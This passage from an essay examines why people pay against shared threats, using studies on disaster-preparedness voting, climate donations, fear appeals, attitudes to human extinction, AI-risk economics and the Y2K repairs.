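Historians have disputed most of the story. John Macnicol argued that evacuation increased prejudice at least as much as it reduced it, because many hosts blamed slum children's lice and bed-wetting on bad mothers. José Harris doubted that wartime solidarity ran as deep as Titmuss believed. Britain had also introduced old-age pensions and national insurance between 1908 and 1911, before either world war. Sweden stayed neutral in both wars and built one of the most generous welfare states in the world.

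Ukraine's draft budget for 2027 fits the compensation argument poorly. It raises the minimum wage by about 10% and an experienced teacher's pay to 65% above its 2025 level, but leaves soldiers' rates of pay unchanged for the fifth year in a row. Soldiers contribute the most to the common defence and are the least free to withhold their contribution, so a government short of money has less need to pay them more.

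## Threats that have not yet struck

Ukrainians are paying for a war that has already reached them, but scientists and governments also warn of dangers that are so far only forecast. Some, such as severe climate change or a pandemic much deadlier than Covid, could harm many more people than any flood. If size alone made people contribute against a common threat, they would already be paying heavily to prevent these dangers.

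### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how American voters respond to federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. They compared results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with federal spending in each county over the previous three years. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost their crops, while preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

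Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. If that spending rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote. Spending on preparedness brought it no detectable gain. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. Counties that received 1% more of it over two election cycles later suffered about 0.105% less damage. Disasters did an average of $47 billion of damage per cycle, so the extra 1%, which cost $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million of damage. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 in a single cycle, with a plausible range of about $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra estimate the total saving per dollar at about $15, after allowing for interest and for defences that wear out. These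 figures are averages over projects that the government chose to fund, and additional projects might save less.

Voting for a president who delivered disaster relief doesn't show that people are willing to contribute. Taxpayers across the country fund the relief, so a county that receives $10 a head pays hardly any of it, and its voters may only be rewarding the president for other people's money. But the same taxpayers fund disaster preparedness, and voters didn't reward the president for that.

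Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why preparedness spending wins no votes. Even projects that started and finished within one presidential term won none, so not knowing whom to thank for a slow project, such as a flood wall that takes ten years to build, does not seem to explain the result. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore care more about receiving the money themselves than about whether it comes before or after a disaster. The estimate for preparedness money paid directly to individuals is too imprecise to show whether this is true.

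Other researchers doubt that voters are so short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who argue that legislators underestimate support for preparedness. Both results could be right if people favour preparedness when asked about it but don't notice it when they vote. Living with the danger doesn't seem to make them notice, because Americans in areas prone to fires or hurricanes are no keener than others to spend on preparedness.

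### One per cent of income

Most people say they would pay to limit climate change. For *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% were willing to contribute 1% of their income, and 89% wanted their governments to do more. People worldwide give about 1% of their income to all causes combined, so if the 69% had average incomes and gave this on top of their current giving, total giving would rise by about two-thirds, but no rise close to that size has happened.

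Some of those who said yes may have been thinking of a tax that everyone would pay. Others may be waiting for others to give first. Our World in Data reports that the same people guessed, on average, that 43% of others in their country would give 1%. People who contribute only if others do will hold back if they believe that most others won't pay.

Willingness to contribute was higher in countries that are more vulnerable to climate change, as we would expect if people who are more exposed to a threat contribute more. But many vulnerable countries are poor, and people in poor countries already give a larger share of their income to charity.

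An experiment in 63 countries shows that people treat easy and laborious action differently. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) gave 59,440 people either one of 11 short exercises about climate change or a passage of literature. They then asked whether people would share a climate fact on social media, and offered them a tedious task. Participants had to search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

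The exercise meant to stir up negative emotions raised sharing the most, by 12.1%. It also seemed to reduce the number of trees, as did three others, including one that made climate change feel closer to home. None of the 11 exercises increased the number of trees.

The alarming message may have discouraged people from doing the work, or it may just have used up their patience. The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who answer online surveys have limited time. After the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, but five other exercises appeared to increase tree planting. Participants' work had also funded 333,333 trees, an average of more than five each, so many had little room to do more. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, which used a version of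 the same task, found that making climate change feel closer made people more willing to work.

*Only in my backyard*, which uses the records of 91,665 regular British donors from 2011 to 2022, finds that people on average became more supportive of the environment only when a flood affected them personally. Floods that hit close neighbours made no difference, except to people with a strong concern for everyone's welfare, who then gave more to green charities. *Environmental attitudes and prosociality following a natural disaster* reports that after the German floods of July 2021, people in affected regions had much the same attitudes, habits and views on climate policy as people elsewhere. The two results are consistent, because most people in a flooded region are not flooded themselves.

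### Fear without a remedy

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for about 70 years, mostly in health campaigns. In a theory Kim Witte published in 1992, people who receive such a message judge whether the danger is real and whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think both are true, they act against the danger. If they believe in the danger but see no remedy, they try to get rid of the fear instead, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. Aristotle had already noticed that fear does not move people who expect that nothing can be done.

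Climate change seems likely to produce denial or avoidance, because one person's effect on it is tiny. Fargo residents who feared a flood could fill sandbags and watch the dike rise, but people who fear climate change have nothing so obvious to do. Knowing how much one contributes to the problem may not help either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people their carbon footprint, a method environmental agencies often recommend, did not change their behavior.

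Palosaari, Herne and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation*, tested the theory with real money. They published their predictions and methods before collecting the main data, so they could not pick flattering results afterwards. They had 1,517 Americans look at threatening or neutral pictures of climate change and write about the subject. Half of each group also read about how effective a climate charity was. Each person then divided $2 between themselves and the charity.

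| | Average fear, from 0 to 6 | Average gift out of $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral pictures, no information on the charity | 4.02 | $1.20 |
| Threatening pictures, no information | 4.23 | $1.21 |
| Neutral pictures, with information | 3.91 | $1.23 |
| Threatening pictures, with information | 4.12 | $1.28 |

The threatening pictures made people slightly more afraid, but the differences in giving were small enough to be due to chance. The theory predicts that fear will raise gifts mainly among people who had read about an effective charity, and there was no clear sign of that. But the experiment may not have offered a credible remedy. People who had read the information found it easier to imagine making up for their own emissions, but they were no more convinced that doing so would slow climate change. They were also already fairly frightened, so the pictures could add little.

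People who were more afraid did give more, whichever pictures they had seen. The same pattern appears in *SURVEY*, a poll of 1,200 people in Britain that the charity GlobalGiving UK and the psychologist Hanna Zagefka ran in April 2024. In it, 90% of people with high climate anxiety were motivated to give to victims of climate-related disasters, compared with 58% of those with low anxiety. People who care a lot about the climate, or about other people, may be both more worried and more generous, so these results don't show that frightening people would make them give.

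UK Fundraising's *Linking disaster causes to climate change does not drive willingness to donate* reports that people became less motivated to donate when Zagefka's team stressed the link between a disaster and climate change, but it doesn't give the size of the drop. Zagefka suggested that the message made people feel threatened, and that threatened people may "bunker down" instead of reaching out to others.

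There are at least two other explanations. An earlier study, which Zagefka described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Donations to Disaster Victims*, found that people gave more after natural disasters than after human-caused ones, and mentioning climate change may make a drought seem human-caused. Sceptics may also have reacted against the message. Chapman and Lickel (2016) found that people who doubted climate change looked for reasons not to help when they read that it had caused a drought. They might say that the victims were to blame or that aid was corrupt, much as some people use doubts about charities as an excuse to refuse ordinary appeals.

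Anxiety also reduced gifts in a German laboratory. Bechtoldt, Keller and colleagues, in *Feeling guilty, anxious or still hopeful?* (2026), showed 301 students a short video meant to make them feel anxious, hopeful or guilty about the climate, or a neutral one. Students who saw the anxiety video were as likely to give, but gave smaller amounts. Those who saw the guilt video, about the human causes of climate change, were more likely to give. The hope video, which showed how people could limit the damage, also led to smaller gifts. If people held back only because they saw no remedy, that video should have raised giving.

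The evidence that fear backfires without a remedy is therefore mixed. Reviews of health campaigns disagree too. Most find that frightening messages change behaviour somewhat whether or not they offer a remedy, but a stricter review found that they work only when people believe they can do something about the threat.

### What people would pay to prevent extinction

Human extinction is a threat to everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of 183 Americans thought it would be bad. On average, they also said that work to reduce the risk deserved funding more than other areas of government spending, such as education and health care.

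Most people seem to think extinction would be bad because of the people it would kill. The researchers used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes in which nobody dies, most people die, or everyone dies. Someone who counts only deaths will see a bigger gap between nobody and 80% dying than between 80% and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second gap was bigger, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from living.

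Among 213 British people who agreed that no deaths would be best and extinction worst, only 23% shared Parfit's view. The share was 50% among people first reminded of the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told that survivors would build a far better world. So people can be persuaded that the future matters, but they don't usually think of it unprompted. An appeal about the loss of countless future lives may therefore move them little more than one about a catastrophe that would kill most people.

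It is easy to agree that preventing human extinction matters, but people give it less priority when they have to rank it against other causes. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group of Americans ranked eight causes, extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

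The typical American in the study thought there was a 5% chance of extinction this century, and said it would have to be 30% for preventing it to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Even 5% is a large risk. In a country of 340 million people, it comes to an average of 170,000 expected deaths a year, more than four times the number who die on American roads. Ranking other priorities higher can still be rational, because the best use of money also depends on how much it can change, and governments know far better how to run hospitals than how to prevent extinction.

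Some participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would need to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they still favoured extinction prevention over causes such as health care about as much as participants who were not asked about the city.

The question in these surveys that comes closest to measuring willingness to pay is how much of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risk. The median answer was 11%, while participants thought the world was spending 2%. The 11% is about eleven times the share of income that people give to charity, but the question was about everyone's money, not the participants' own. Participants also thought governments could reduce the risk much more (5.8 on a seven-point scale) than ordinary citizens could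 (3.0). Someone with those beliefs can sincerely want the world to spend a large share of its income on the problem and still see no point in donating $20.

Surveys about AI show how much the wording matters. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 48% of its American participants agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. That is hard to reconcile with a typical estimate of 5% for extinction from all causes, even allowing for the different people and year. People who agree with such a statement are probably expressing worry more than estimating a probability.

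Economists have calculated that it can make sense to pay enormous sums to remove a threat. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who wants the best for everyone would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk that advanced AI kills everyone immediately. That result depends on how the model values extra consumption, and under other assumptions the planner would give up almost everything or would not build the AI at all.

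In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a risk of death of about 0.3% from Covid-19. He argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile against AI if its risk is at least as large. This comparison is a reasonable guide to how much people should pay, but it predicts poorly what they will contribute before a threat strikes. In 2019, when a pandemic was only a forecast, nobody was asking Americans to give up 4% of their income to prevent one. They accepted the losses once the virus was already killing people, and governments ordered many of the closures.

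### Paying before a known date

People sometimes pay large sums before a threat arrives. In the 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat "00" as 1900. Banks could have miscalculated interest, and factories and power stations might have shut down. In late 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government would spend about $100 billion on the problem. The federal government's share was about $8 billion.

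Businesses therefore paid most of the cost, and it was in their own interest to do so. A company that repaired its payroll system made sure it could pay its own staff, whatever other companies did. Regulators required companies listed on the stock market to report on their preparations, and they inspected banks. Large customers asked suppliers for proof that they were ready, and directors feared lawsuits if their systems failed. Households contributed mainly through taxes and prices, without anyone having to appeal to their generosity.

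The year 2000 computer bug shows that people will sometimes pay to prevent a threat before it strikes, but it was an easy case. Programmers could find the bug by reading the code and knew how to fix it, the deadline could not move, and most of the benefit of each repair went to whoever paid for it. Climate change has almost none of these advantages.

Success also left the people who had paid with little visible benefit. Few systems failed on the day, even in some countries that had spent much less, and critics said the money had been wasted. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may similarly undervalue disaster preparedness because nobody can see the damage that a flood wall prevented.

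### Why size is not enough

A large threat can be worth no more to prevent than a much smaller one if it is unlikely and may be far off. Suppose a woman faces a 50% chance that a river will destroy her $200,000 house next week, so her average loss is $100,000. She also accepts the typical estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction this century, spreads it evenly over the years and expects to live for another 40. If she values her life at $10 million, her average loss from this risk is $5,000 a year. At 4% interest, 40 years of those losses are equivalent to about $99,000 today. If she cares only about herself, she would therefore pay about the same to remove either danger, even though she values her life fifty times as much as her house.

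The remedies differ much more. If a dike would remove the whole risk of flooding and the best available programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, the programme is worth only about $9,900 to her. About 8,000 households might share the cost of the dike, while eight billion people would benefit from the programme. A gift to the programme would therefore do far less for her own safety than a gift to the dike, even if both plans cost the same per person.

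A remedy's expected benefit doubles if the loss is twice as large, if it is twice as likely, or if the remedy removes twice as much of the risk. People do not seem to respond equally to these changes. When the deaths in a disaster double, gifts rise by much less than double, and most people see extinction as little worse than near-extinction. Doubts about the remedy can matter far more, as they did in Barrett and Dannenberg's games when groups did not know how much money would be enough to prevent the loss.

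The evidence that people contribute more when a threat is more certain is weaker. Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues said that a higher probability of extinction would change their priorities, but making their own standard easier to meet did not change them. In the collective-risk game, a higher risk raised contributions, but far less than proportionally. No comparable experiment has made people believe that a real catastrophe is much more likely.

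People can't put off helping when a threat is near. If it is ten years away, someone who plans to help can wait another year with almost no consequence, and do the same the year after. Fargo's volunteers could not wait, because sandbags filled after the river crested would have protected nobody.
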